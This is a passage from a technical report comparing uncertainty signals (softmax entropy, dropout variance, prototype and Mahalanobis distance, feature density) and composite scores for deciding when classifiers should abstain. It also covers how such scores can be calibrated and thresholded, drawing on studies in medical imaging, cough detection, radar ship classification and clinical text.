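4. Otherwise, compute the softmax entropy. Report the input as ambiguous if the entropy is high, and accept the answer if it is low.

Both thresholds come from the training data. The density threshold is presumably the value that 99% of training points exceed. The rule as written in the 2021 text would reject 99% of training points, and the text's sample code flags high densities instead of low ones, so an implementer should check the direction of the comparison.

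The order matters because entropy is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues prove this for ensembles, and their argument also applies to dropout passes. If two inputs have the same predictive entropy, the one with more disagreement has the lower expected entropy, so at least one network must give it a lower entropy than it gives the other input. B and C (unstable) both have a predictive entropy of 0.86, but C's two passes have entropies of 0.36 and 0.39, so someone who had only one of those passes would think C safer than B.

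A test with digits and pictures of clothing showed the same problem. Entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but its values for clothing were arbitrary and overlapped with those for digits. Density separated clothing from digits, but not clear digits from ambiguous ones. In two networks without residual layers and spectral normalisation, the densities of clothing and digits also overlapped.

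In the digit experiments, Mukhoti and colleagues let each layer stretch distances by a factor of up to 3. The guarantee against feature collapse requires a factor below 1, so the evidence that their method prevents collapse is experimental. When a network trained on CIFAR-100 was tested with unfamiliar images from Tiny ImageNet, density had an AUROC of 78.1% without normalisation, lower than entropy's 81.5%. With normalisation, density reached 83.1% and entropy 82.6%.

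The density check can fail on harder cases. In separating ImageNet images from a set of difficult images from other classes, it had an AUROC of 59.4% with a ResNet-50, compared with 50.7% for entropy. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested how well 18 methods could tell ordinary ImageNet photographs from moderately corrupted copies, and DDU came last, at 67.5%. When the density check misses an unfamiliar input, the decision depends on entropy, which is unreliable for such inputs.

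### What an ordered check adds to a sum

Suppose a system uses prototype distance instead of density, with thresholds of 2.0 for distance and 0.6 for entropy. It releases A (clear), reports B and C as ambiguous and reports D as unfamiliar. D's low entropy offset its extreme distance in the sum, but it cannot do so here. The system mislabels C because, without dropout, it does not measure instability.

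If the system only answers or abstains, the order of the checks makes no difference. The system accepts an input exactly when both signals are below their thresholds, and so does the maximum in the first view if each signal has its own threshold. Checking in order also provides a reason for each rejection. When both signals are high, the system reports the input as unfamiliar and ignores the entropy.

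Keeping the signals separate requires a second threshold. To reject 10% of familiar inputs, a designer can reject 1% for low density and then 9.1% of the remainder for high entropy, or 5% and then 5.3%. Choosing between these pairs requires estimating how many unfamiliar inputs will arrive and how much harm they will cause.

Separate thresholds can also accept an input that is close to both limits, even when the combined cost of answering is too high. With both costs at 0.1, the cost-based rule allows an error probability of up to 0.125 or a density ratio of up to 1, but not both at once. An ordered check with these two limits would accept an input with an error probability of 0.12 and a ratio of 0.9. The cost of answering it is 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.186, almost twice the 0.1 for rejecting it.

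Software for selective prediction often needs a single score. The default DDU implementation in the *probly* library (2026) provides no total uncertainty score, so selective prediction falls back on softmax entropy. This removes the density check, so D looks as safe as A.

### The case for softmax alone

The benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues gives a reason to consider using the top softmax probability alone. It measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, reported here in thousandths, where lower is better. With their vision transformer, the top probability scored 86 and the Mahalanobis distance 188 on wildlife photographs similar to the training set. On tissue images that differed from the training set, the scores were 62.5 and 95.1. Averaging over dropout passes scored 304 on those tissue images, perhaps because dropout made the classifier itself less accurate.

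These results compare scores one at a time, so they do not test whether adding distance to softmax would help.

Two years later, Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods detected errors on ImageNet about as well as an ordinary network, with AUROCs within 0.014 of the network's. Two methods that learn a distribution over class probabilities did considerably better, but their classifiers were less accurate, so they lost the advantage when the task was to abstain. Error detection on ImageNet held up even when image corruption cut accuracy to below 25%. On CIFAR-10 it deteriorated along with accuracy, so results on a small benchmark may not hold on a large one.

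More recent medical results are less favourable to softmax. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* tested four vision-language models on chest X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs, with the images corrupted, the text corrupted or the two mismatched. Entropy-based signals were only weakly correlated with correctness in every condition.

Toure and Stephens graded retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and counted only one kind of error, grading an eye as safe when it needs treatment. The table shows how often this happened among eyes needing treatment when the system answered 80% of all cases.

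| Score used to withhold answers | Dangerous misses at 80% coverage |
|---|---|
| One minus top probability | 43.9% |
| Entropy | 40.1% |
| Mutual information | 33.9% |
| Largest disagreement term among the grades needing treatment | 30.2% |

The best score is still a single signal, chosen for the error that matters, but disagreement may not be why it performed best. If missed disease is the only error that matters, Chow's reasoning suggests withholding "safe" grades in order of the averaged probability that the eye needs treatment. Toure and Stephens did not include that score among the ten they compared.

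A single confidence score can also make a model refuse some kinds of input more often than others. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) examines this for image backgrounds in vision-language models. It cites Jones and colleagues (2021), who found that selective classification can magnify disparities between groups.

### The case for prototype distance alone

In *Prototype-Based Selective Prediction for Multimodal Instruction Models*, Soares, Vital Brazil and colleagues base abstention on distances to prototypes and on margins, without retraining the underlying model. They report that this method consistently beat the top softmax probability and other embedding-based scores on CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant, and on MedVQA, a set of questions about medical images. On MedVQA, the nearest prototypes also showed clinically meaningful ambiguity, so the same computation supplied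 an explanation.

A margin is usually the gap between the distances to the nearest and second-nearest prototypes, $d_1$ and $d_2$. Some algebra shows why it can do the work of two signals:

$$d_2-d_1=\frac{d_2^2-d_1^2}{d_1+d_2}.$$

In the classifier of Snell and colleagues, the numerator is the log ratio of the two highest class probabilities, so it is small for ambiguous inputs. The denominator grows as the input moves away from the prototypes. A's margin is 1.11, D's is 0.17 and B's is about 0.01, so one threshold can flag both B and D, with no weights to choose.

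The margin fails to identify distant inputs in some directions. If two prototypes are 2 units apart and an input lies 10 units beyond one of them on the same line, its distances to them are 10 and 12. Its margin is then 2, the same as for an input exactly on a prototype. The distance itself would show that the input is far away, which is a good reason to use both quantities.

Distance without a margin can confuse ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that in DUQ, an earlier method that scores inputs by their closeness to class centres, an ambiguous input between two centres can look as far from both as an unfamiliar one. In the ImageNet benchmark, the Mahalanobis distance could not separate right from wrong answers to familiar images. It detected corrupted images best, but only at the corruption strength used to tune it.

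Other scores based on embeddings have also done well. Sarkar et al. (2026) average the embeddings of retrieved neighbours to reduce noise. Their paper, *Leveraging Data to Say No*, reports better results than other selective methods on captioning, image-text matching and fine-grained classification.

### Can aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty be separated?

Designers who keep the signals separate often label entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and distance or disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, and use the label to choose the system's response. Critics doubt that the signals measure what these labels describe.

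*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that expected entropy only estimates the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, and that the estimate can be very inaccurate. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The predictive entropy of the next toss is 0.69 nats, of which 0.50 is expected entropy and 0.19 is mutual information. Unlimited tosses would remove all 0.69 nats if the coin has two heads and none if it is fair, so the split is wrong for both coins, although it is right on average over all biases. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the "aleatoric" term averages over hypotheses because the learner does not know which one is true.

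Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object to both measures and question whether the two uncertainties should add up to a total. One of their requirements is that an epistemic measure should depend on how much the predictions vary and not on their mean. Mutual information does not meet this requirement. With two classes, passes that give one class probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020, while passes that give it 0 and 0.2, also 0.2 apart, have 0.075. Toure and Stephens defend this behaviour because it keeps disagreement about rare diseases visible, so the requirement is open to dispute.

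Mucsányi and colleagues split predictive entropy into its two terms for twelve methods, including dropout, and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between the terms on ImageNet. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training set, but they estimate that this would produce a correlation of at most 0.45. Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of only 0.15 with the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax network. These results count against splitting one set of passes into two kinds of uncertainty, but they support pairing entropy with distance.

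Correlation is an imperfect test of whether two uncertainty estimates are separate. Toure and Stephens cite a proof by de Jong and colleagues that valid estimates of the two uncertainties must be correlated, so a high correlation alone does not show failure. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) found correlations below 0.1 in object detection and took this as confirmation that its two estimates were separate. But a random number would also be uncorrelated with entropy. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) acknowledges that two signals can have a low rank correlation and still depend on the same hidden factor.

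Some methods mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by design. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) examines a family of regression methods that compute the epistemic estimate by dividing the aleatoric one by a learned number. Noise in the data therefore affects the epistemic estimate too, and for one such method the two estimates had a rank correlation of 1.00.

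These findings undermine any score presented as the sum of two distinct uncertainties, since it may count one quantity twice. They weaken the case for separate labelled signals at least as much. If the "epistemic" and "aleatoric" estimates rise and fall together, few inputs will be high on one and low on the other, so a system cannot use the labels to respond differently to the two kinds of case. A wrong label can also lead to the wrong response, such as collecting more data on digits that will always be ambiguous.

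The usual reply is that a score can rank errors well whatever it is called. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, recommends starting from a task such as abstention and choosing estimators that solve it, without calling them aleatoric or epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman likewise accept that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who must make a decision.

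This reply works best for a composite or single score used only to decide when to abstain. A system that chooses between responses needs evidence that each signal identifies the cases that will benefit from the response it triggers. In the digit experiment, labelling the low-density digits improved the classifier, which is such evidence for feature density whether or not density measures epistemic uncertainty.

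## Do the three signals catch different errors?

A composite score can beat its best component only if another signal flags errors that the best one misses. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors, and a threshold on entropy flags 50 of them. A threshold on distance flags 30, but 28 of those are among the 50. Adding distance then catches only two more errors, and it also adds false alarms. Most comparisons score each signal separately, which shows how informative each one is but not how many errors it would catch that the others miss.

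### How good a second signal has to be

In AURA-E, the abstention method of *AURA*, a composite score was worse than entropy alone at detecting wrong answers about which antibiotics worked against a bacterial sample. A short calculation shows how adding a weak signal can make a composite worse.

Assume that each signal follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers, but with a higher mean for wrong ones. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values at which $\Phi$ equals the two signals' AUROCs. If both signals have the same scale, and have correlation $\rho$ among right answers and among wrong ones, their sum has

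$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}\right).$$

The numerator measures the gap between right and wrong answers, and the denominator measures the noise. AURA-E's entropy and context signals have AUROCs of 0.821 and 0.55, so $z_1$ is 0.92 and $z_2$ is 0.13. If the signals are independent, their sum has an AUROC of $\Phi(1.05/1.41)$, or 0.77. Adding the context signal widens the gap by 14% but increases the noise by 41%.

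For an equal-weight sum to beat entropy alone here, a second signal would need an AUROC of at least 0.65 if it were independent of entropy, or 0.75 if their correlation were 0.5. Better weights can keep a weak signal from making the combined score worse than entropy alone, but they can't add information. The best possible weighting gives the context signal about a seventh of entropy's weight and raises the AUROC only from 0.821 to 0.823. Two signals that each have an AUROC of 0.82 would reach 0.90 together if they were independent, but only 0.85 if their correlation were 0.6.

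Entropy is AURA-E's main signal. Its other signals include the margin between the two best candidates and the agreement between different crops of the same image. Both depend on how well each candidate explains the image, as entropy does, so they probably overlap with it. Withholding 20% of answers raised the share that were completely correct from 95.47% to 97.86%, so the withheld answers contained about 62% of the errors.

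### Distance and confident errors

*SECURE-AI*, the study of cough detection, gives the clearest evidence that distance can catch errors that probabilities miss. On 12,161 test recordings, the network reported 3,168 coughs, of which 1,269 were false alarms. The Mahalanobis distance to the average correctly detected cough averaged 44.7 for real coughs and 63.4 for false alarms, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.86.

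One person listened to 186 of the false alarms and found 61% were speech, such as someone counting or reciting letters. The network was mostly confident about these sounds, and its predictions varied little across dropout passes, so only the prototype distance flagged them. Muffled and weak coughs that the network missed had high expected entropy. Supporters of composite scores predict this pattern, but the comparison describes the signals with levels such as "low" and "elevated" and does not count the errors each signal catches alone.

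The meaning of the prototype distance also depends on the predicted class. Among the 8,993 recordings that the network labelled as non-cough, a low distance indicated a missed cough, with an AUROC of 0.82. Because the only prototype is a cough, the distance works as a second cough detector. A formula that always adds it to the uncertainty would therefore rank many missed coughs among the least uncertain answers. A designer could reverse the sign for non-cough answers, or add prototypes for other sounds and measure the distance to the predicted class's prototype.

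The final system applies two checks in sequence instead of adding the signals together. It requires a recalibrated cough probability above 0.54, then rejects detections whose prototype distance is too large. It averages the predictions over dropout passes but does not use the disagreement between passes, which was nearly zero for both right and wrong answers. With a distance limit that kept 90% of the correctly detected coughs, false alarms fell from 1,269 to 440. Precision, the share of reported coughs that were real, rose from 59.9% to 79.5%, while the share of all coughs detected fell from 70.2% to 63.2%. These figures count rejected detections as non-coughs rather than abstentions.

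The researchers chose that limit using the labelled test recordings, so it only illustrates what a well-placed limit could achieve. When they chose a limit of 39.5 on validation data, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the share of coughs detected) was 82.0% on that data but 34.3% on the test set. They had also used the validation coughs to calculate the mean and covariance for the distance, so those coughs lay closer to the centre than new ones did. The average distance was 30.8 for validation coughs and 44.7, beyond the limit, for real coughs in the test set. The AUROC of 0.86 is unaffected by this problem because it does not depend on the choice of limit.

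*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* tests distance on inputs from a class absent from training. The researchers used six pretrained networks and two sets of radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They left one class out of training at a time and measured how well each score separated it from the known classes. The table gives AUROCs in percent, where 50 is chance.

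| Dataset and unknown class | One minus top probability | Dropout variance | Distance to nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip, cargo | 62.9 | 51.7 | 59.6 |
| FUSARShip, fishing | 42.1 | 49.0 | 66.3 |
| FUSARShip, tanker | 42.5 | 50.2 | 87.9 |
| OpenSARShip, cargo | 45.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 |
| OpenSARShip, fishing | 75.0 | 52.0 | 82.9 |
| OpenSARShip, tanker | 58.4 | 51.5 | 48.0 |

Each figure comes from whichever of the six networks did best with that score, so the results are optimistic and the figures in a row can come from different networks. Even so, distance ranged from excellent to slightly worse than chance. The top probability did better than distance in two of the six cases but was worse than chance in three, where the networks tended to be more confident about the unknown ships than about the known ones.

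No single set of weights would suit all these cases, and an operator does not know in advance which kind of unknown ship will appear. Suppose one network had the FUSARShip tanker figures for both top probability and distance, and the two signals were independent. By the formula above, their equal-weight sum would have an AUROC of 0.76, below the 0.88 for distance alone. With the OpenSARShip fishing figures, the same sum would reach 0.87, above the 0.83 for distance alone.

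Distance was nearly useless for detecting ordinary errors on known classes, with AUROCs from 42 to 57 across the six networks and two datasets. The most accurate network scored 42 on FUSARShip, which means its wrong answers there tended to lie closer to a prototype than its right ones.

Training on one dataset and testing on the other widened the range to 35 to 76. On the same test images, one network had an AUROC of 35 for distance to the nearest class mean but 67 for distance to the mean of all training images. The choice of prototype can therefore matter more than whether distance is included at all. The study gives no softmax results for these ordinary errors and does not test entropy, so it can't show whether adding distance to either would help detect them.

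### Entropy and distance in one score

Medical texts provide a direct test of the combination. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* compares 17 scores on eight tasks and introduces HUQ-2. The original HUQ switches formulas at a distance threshold, which makes the score jump, whereas HUQ-2 uses one formula for every input. Let $r_A$ be the percentile rank of an aleatoric signal such as one minus the top probability, and $r_E$ the percentile rank of a distance or density signal. Apart from a constant factor, the score is

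$$U=(1-\alpha)\,r_E^2\left(1-\frac{r_A}{c}\right)+\alpha\,r_A^2\left(1-\frac{r_E}{c}\right).$$

The designer chooses $\alpha$ and $c$ (1, 2 or 3) on labelled validation data. Squaring makes one extreme rank count for more than two moderate ones. With $\alpha=0.5$, $c=2$ and the ranks from the first view, D (unfamiliar) scores 0.45, B (ambiguous) and C (unstable) both score 0.40, and A (clear) scores 0.03. An unremarkable input with a rank of 0.45 on both signals scores 0.16. HUQ-2 therefore places D above the unremarkable input, unlike the equal-weight sum.

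Setting $c=1$ is dangerous because both brackets become zero for an input that ranks highest on both signals. Its score is then zero, so the most suspicious input looks safer than A. The designer may reject this setting after validation, but only if the validation set contains such inputs.

The table shows how well each score ranked the cases when the system rejected up to half of them. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means a random one, and a negative value means a ranking worse than random. The HUQ-2 column uses the Mahalanobis distance, and the last column gives the best result among all 17 scores.

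| Task | One minus top probability | Entropy | Dropout variance | Mahalanobis distance | HUQ-2 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital mortality | 0.38 | −0.27 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.49, dropout variance |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.28 | −0.06 | 0.40 | 0.47, HUQ with robust density |
| Hospital diagnosis codes | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.34, HUQ-2 |
| Depression, essays | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.57, HUQ with robust density |
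| Depression, social media | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.24, HUQ-2 with DDU density |
| Anxiety, letters | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.11, Mahalanobis distance |
| Anxiety, picture descriptions | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.16 | 0.11 | −0.16 | 0.11, Mahalanobis distance |
| Anxiety, pandemic comments | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.18, HUQ with DDU density |

The mortality row must contain an error, because entropy scores −0.27 and one minus the top probability scores 0.38. With two classes, entropy rises whenever the top probability falls, so the two measures must put the cases in the same order and receive the same value. They do on all five depression and anxiety tasks, which also have two classes. The gap between the two highest probabilities should also give the same order, but on mortality it scores −0.27, like entropy. The most likely explanation is that someone reversed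 the sign of the entropy and gap measures for this task. If so, entropy should score about 0.38, and the row is not evidence that entropy fails on mortality.

A hybrid came first or joint first on five of the eight tasks, dropout variance on one and the Mahalanobis distance on two. This count is biased towards the hybrids because six of the 17 scores are hybrids, which gave them several chances to come first. The depression and anxiety results are also very noisy. Those datasets contain only 190 to 557 texts each, including the training texts, and many of the standard deviations across training runs are larger than the differences between methods.

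The two diagnosis tasks are better evidence for combining signals. On the hospital codes, HUQ-2 scored 0.34, while the top probability and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.25 and 0.26. The standard deviations were about 0.01, so the gain is too large to be training noise. On outpatient diagnosis, which has 363 classes, robust density alone scored 0.17 and the top probability 0.40, while HUQ, which combines them, scored 0.47. Density must have ranked some errors higher than the top probability did, although this result comes from a single trained model.

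HUQ-2 did not consistently improve on HUQ. The study compared the two methods using each of three distance or density signals on eight tasks. HUQ-2 scored higher in 13 of the 24 comparisons, lower in nine, and the same in two. The choice of signals, and whether they suit the task, seems to matter at least as much as the formula that combines them.

### What dropout adds

None of those hybrids includes dropout variance, even though it did best on hospital mortality when the system could reject at most half the cases. It scored 0.49, clearly above the 0.38 for the top probability. When the system could reject any share of cases, HUQ-2 with the Mahalanobis distance did better than dropout variance, at 0.69 against 0.66. On the hospital diagnosis codes, all three dropout scores were worse than a random order. The two tasks used different networks but the same dropout method with 20 passes, so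 the same method can be useful in one setting and harmful in another.

*SECURE-AI* seems to provide even stronger evidence against dropout. Predictive entropy over 20 passes averaged 0.451 on wrong predictions and 0.571 on right ones, whereas a useful uncertainty score should be higher on wrong predictions. Keeping only the half of the predictions with the lowest entropy reduced accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%.

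These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The network's accuracy was 16.5 points below its average confidence, which must therefore have been about 0.95. If confidence means the probability of the more likely class, the average entropy with two classes could be at most 0.21, but the two reported averages imply an overall mean entropy of about 0.54. Dropout could cause this difference only by changing the probabilities substantially, and the study found that the averaged predictions closely followed the ordinary ones. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the reversed entropy is weak evidence about dropout in general.

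The radar study also found dropout variance close to useless, with AUROCs of 49 to 52 for unknown ships and 51 to 52 for ordinary errors within a dataset. It used dropout only in the small classifier on top of each frozen network, at a rate of 0.2 and with ten passes. The features were therefore the same in every pass, so the variance could reflect only how the classifier responded to them.

This set-up may explain why dropout missed unknown ships, but it does not fully explain why it missed ordinary errors. Near a class boundary, small changes in the final layers can alter the probabilities substantially, so the variance should have detected some errors there. Values this close to 50 for every network suggest that most of the measured variation was noise. The result counts against applying dropout only in the final layers, but it is weak evidence about dropout throughout a network, the form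 used in the medical-text study.

Khallaf and Sharoff give dropout a better test. They trained a multilingual language model to label sentences as simple or complex and then applied it to new kinds of text. The table shows how much the average F1 score for the two classes rose, in percentage points, when the system withheld its 15% most uncertain answers. The encyclopaedia texts pair Wikipedia articles with simpler versions written for children.

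| Test texts | One minus top probability, ordinary pass | One minus top probability, averaged over dropout | Dropout variance | Mahalanobis distance | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan encyclopaedia | −0.13 | 2.61 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.81 |
| French encyclopaedia | 2.15 | 2.85 | 2.14 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| Spanish encyclopaedia | 2.64 | 2.98 | 3.21 | 2.45 | 2.48 |
| Spanish news | −0.16 | 2.78 | 1.84 | −3.13 | −2.28 |

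Averaging the probabilities over 20 dropout passes helped on all four sets, and on three of them it helped more than measuring the variance between passes. Predictive entropy benefits in the same way because it also uses averaged probabilities, and with two classes it ranks predictions in exactly the same order as the averaged top probability. A composite that includes predictive entropy therefore already gets most of the benefit of dropout seen here, even without the variance. The Spanish news figures are the least reliable because that set has only 334 sentences and the standard deviations for these scores range from 4 to 8 points.

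On familiar text, the order was different. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.67 in Arabic and 0.72 in English, while dropout variance had 0.64 and 0.63. HUQ, at 0.67 and 0.73, hardly improved on distance. All these gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, except perhaps the one between distance and dropout variance in English.

Khallaf and Sharoff compare many measures and call distance the most reliable on familiar text, but they prefer dropout when the language or domain changes. This conflicts with the usual argument that distance protects a system against unfamiliar inputs. A children's encyclopaedia article, for example, can differ from the training texts in ways that have little to do with whether the model judges its difficulty correctly, and distance then flags many correct answers. In Spanish news, withholding the most distant sentences lowered the F1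 score by about three points on average.

The signals also differ in computing time. On the same graphics card, scoring one test fold took about 1.6 seconds with the softmax output, 5.8 seconds with the Mahalanobis distance and 21.1 seconds with dropout.

*Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes* allows a rough check on whether dropout variance adds anything to entropy. The study predicts protein functions in 24 protein interaction networks. Entropy correlated at 0.84 to 0.89 with the model's loss on each protein, and dropout variance at 0.30 to 0.53. The comparison is biased towards entropy because the loss is cross-entropy, and for a calibrated model the expected cross-entropy equals the entropy of the prediction.

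If variance were related to the loss only through its overlap with entropy, its correlation with the loss would equal entropy's correlation with the loss multiplied by the correlation between the two signals, which ranges from 0.49 to 0.67. Pairing the lowest values gives 0.84 × 0.49 = 0.41, and pairing the highest gives 0.89 × 0.67 = 0.60. The observed correlations between variance and the loss, 0.30 and 0.53, are both lower. If these pairings are right, variance added no information about high losses beyond what entropy provided, and a regression would give it a slightly negative weight.

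The same study added a signal from outside the model's predictions, a measure of how remote each protein is in the interaction network, after removing the part that depends on the protein's number of connections. In 19 of the 24 networks, this signal explained some loss that entropy and simpler network measures did not, even after correcting for the improvement a random signal would produce. The gain was at most 0.37% of the variance those measures left unexplained, and it made almost no difference to selective prediction.

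## Can a combined score be calibrated, and does its threshold hold on new data?

A weighted average of percentile ranks has a mean of about 0.5 on every reference set, so it cannot be a probability of error. If it were, it would imply that half of all answers are wrong, whether the classifier's true error rate is 30% or 1%. A combined score of 0.7 means only that the input ranks fairly high on the signals taken together.

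Calibrating the softmax probabilities first does not solve this. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant. With two classes, this changes the entropies but not their order. If the designer also rescales the reference cases, the percentile ranks and the composite score stay the same.

A designer could instead turn each signal into a calibrated probability of error and average those probabilities, but the average is miscalibrated too. Suppose entropy and distance can each be low or high, and the four combinations are equally common.

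| Entropy | Distance | True error rate | Forecast from entropy | Forecast from distance | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 2% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Low | High | 10% | 6% | 30% | 18% |
| High | Low | 10% | 30% | 6% | 18% |
| High | High | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Averaging two calibrated forecasts of error can give a forecast that is not calibrated. Suppose 30% of inputs with high entropy get a wrong answer, as do 30% of inputs for which the second signal is high, but half the answers are wrong when both signals are high. The average forecast for those inputs is still 30%, because an average can never exceed the higher of the two forecasts, even when the signals together are stronger evidence of error than either alone.

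A density forecast gives a probability distribution for a quantity such as rainfall. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites Hora's proof that any nontrivial weighted average of two calibrated density forecasts is uncalibrated. According to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), the combined forecast is too spread out. *Forecast combinations* (2022) adds that averaging can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident, and that some researchers prefer non-linear combinations. A designer therefore has to calibrate the final score, even if its components are already calibrated.

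### Expected calibration error and temperature scaling

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and weights each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here acc is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf is their average confidence. Suppose one bin holds 800 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 93% are correct, and another holds 200 answers with an average confidence of 0.70, of which 60% are correct. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036. For a composite score, the designer first converts the score into a predicted error rate, then compares that rate with the observed error rate in each bin.

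A low ECE does not make a score useful. *Aurora* describes a classifier that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time. Its ECE is 0, but its confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

A designer fits the temperature $T$ by choosing the value that gives the true classes of held-out examples the highest probability. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the top probability is 0.936 without scaling, 0.736 with $T=2$ and 0.991 with $T=0.62$. Scaling never changes the predicted class, but it can change which predictions pass a fixed threshold. The cough detector in *SECURE-AI* reported a cough when the probability of one exceeded 0.7, and the fitted temperature was 8.57. In a two-class softmax, a probability must be above 0.999 before that scaling to stay above 0.7 afterwards, so the researchers had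 to lower the threshold. On a second collection of sounds the best temperature was 3.62, so the first temperature did not carry over.

*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that calibrates one set of probabilities but uses another to decide which cases to defer. Sharma trained a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 to sort brain MRI scans into three tumour types and "no tumour". Both networks were slightly underconfident, which Sharma attributes to label smoothing, a training technique that discourages probabilities near 1. Temperature scaling, with an average temperature of 0.62, cut the ECE of the ordinary pass from 0.066 to 0.020 for the transformer and from 0.072 to 0.016 for the ResNet-50. But the system deferred cases by predictive entropy, computed from probabilities averaged over 20 dropout passes, and those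 probabilities still had ECEs of 0.070 and 0.074.

Entropy was still useful for ranking scans. Withholding the 5% of scans with the highest entropy raised accuracy from about 96% to 98%. On 1,112 test scans, this defers about 56 and catches about 20 errors, but misses about as many. Sharma chose the 5% by sorting the test scans, so the result does not show that a threshold set beforehand would defer 5% of new scans. Sharma had also planned to test out-of-distribution images but had no suitable set, so the study does not show how entropy behaves on unfamiliar scans.

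### From a composite score to an error rate

A designer who has held-out predictions marked right or wrong can fit a curve that maps the composite score to the error rate. One way is to fit the logistic regression from the second view with the composite score as its only input.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the error rate never falls as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has the higher error rate. For the ten predictions in the report's opening table, the fitted curve has four steps.

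| Composite score | Cases | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 1 to 3 | 0 |
| 0.08 to 0.30 | 4 to 7 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 8 and 9 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 1 |

Case 4 is wrong, but cases 5 to 7 are right, so the method pools all four. With a rejection cost of 0.1, the system now answers only cases 1 to 3, at an average cost of 0.07 per input, compared with 0.16 when the raw scores were used as probabilities. The improvement is overstated, because it was measured on the same ten cases that produced the curve, and three right answers cannot establish an error rate of zero. Isotonic regression needs many errors to be reliable. Logistic regression needs fewer but fits badly if the true relationship doesn't follow a logistic curve.

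Calibration of this kind does not improve the ranking. As Maganti and Gowda (2026) point out in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, any strictly increasing conversion leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so a system that defers a fixed share of cases defers the same ones as before. Isotonic regression can lose information because it gives every case on a step the same value. Keeping the original score as well preserves the order within each step.

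### Equal scores with different causes

Input B (ambiguous) has an equal-weight composite score of 0.48. An input with moderate ranks on all three signals can have the same score, and so can one with an extreme prototype distance and low ranks on entropy and dropout variance.

| Reason for the score | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate ranks on all signals | 900 | 18 | 2% |
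| Extreme entropy only | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Extreme distance only | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 76 | 7.6% |

A calibrated conversion gives all 1,000 cases an error rate of 7.6%, which is correct on average. With a loss of 1 per error and 0.1 per rejection, the system answers every case and makes 76 errors, for a total loss of 76. Rejecting the 100 cases with an extreme signal would have reduced the total to 28, with 18 from the remaining errors and 10 from the rejections.

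The average also depends on the mix of causes. If 100 more cases with extreme distance arrive, the error rate at this score rises to 15%, even though the classifier and formula are the same.

Averaging across predicted classes can hide the same problem. If 95% of the answers at some score are "healthy" with an error rate of 1%, and 5% are "tumour" with an error rate of 61%, the average error rate is only 4%. Computing the calibration error separately for each predicted class, and for inputs grouped by which signal is extreme, can reveal such gaps. A regression fitted to the separate signals, as in the second view, can treat B and D (unfamiliar) differently. No conversion of the finished composite can do that, because its only input is that one number.

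### Setting a threshold by cost or by budget

An operator who knows the costs can use Chow's rule to compare the calibrated error rate with the cost of a rejection. One with limited staff can instead set the threshold from the review budget. If staff can check 10 of every 200 cases a day, the operator can set the threshold at the 95th percentile of held-out scores, which requires no labels. The number of flagged cases will still vary by chance, from about 4 to 16 on most days, so the operator needs spare review capacity or a queue.

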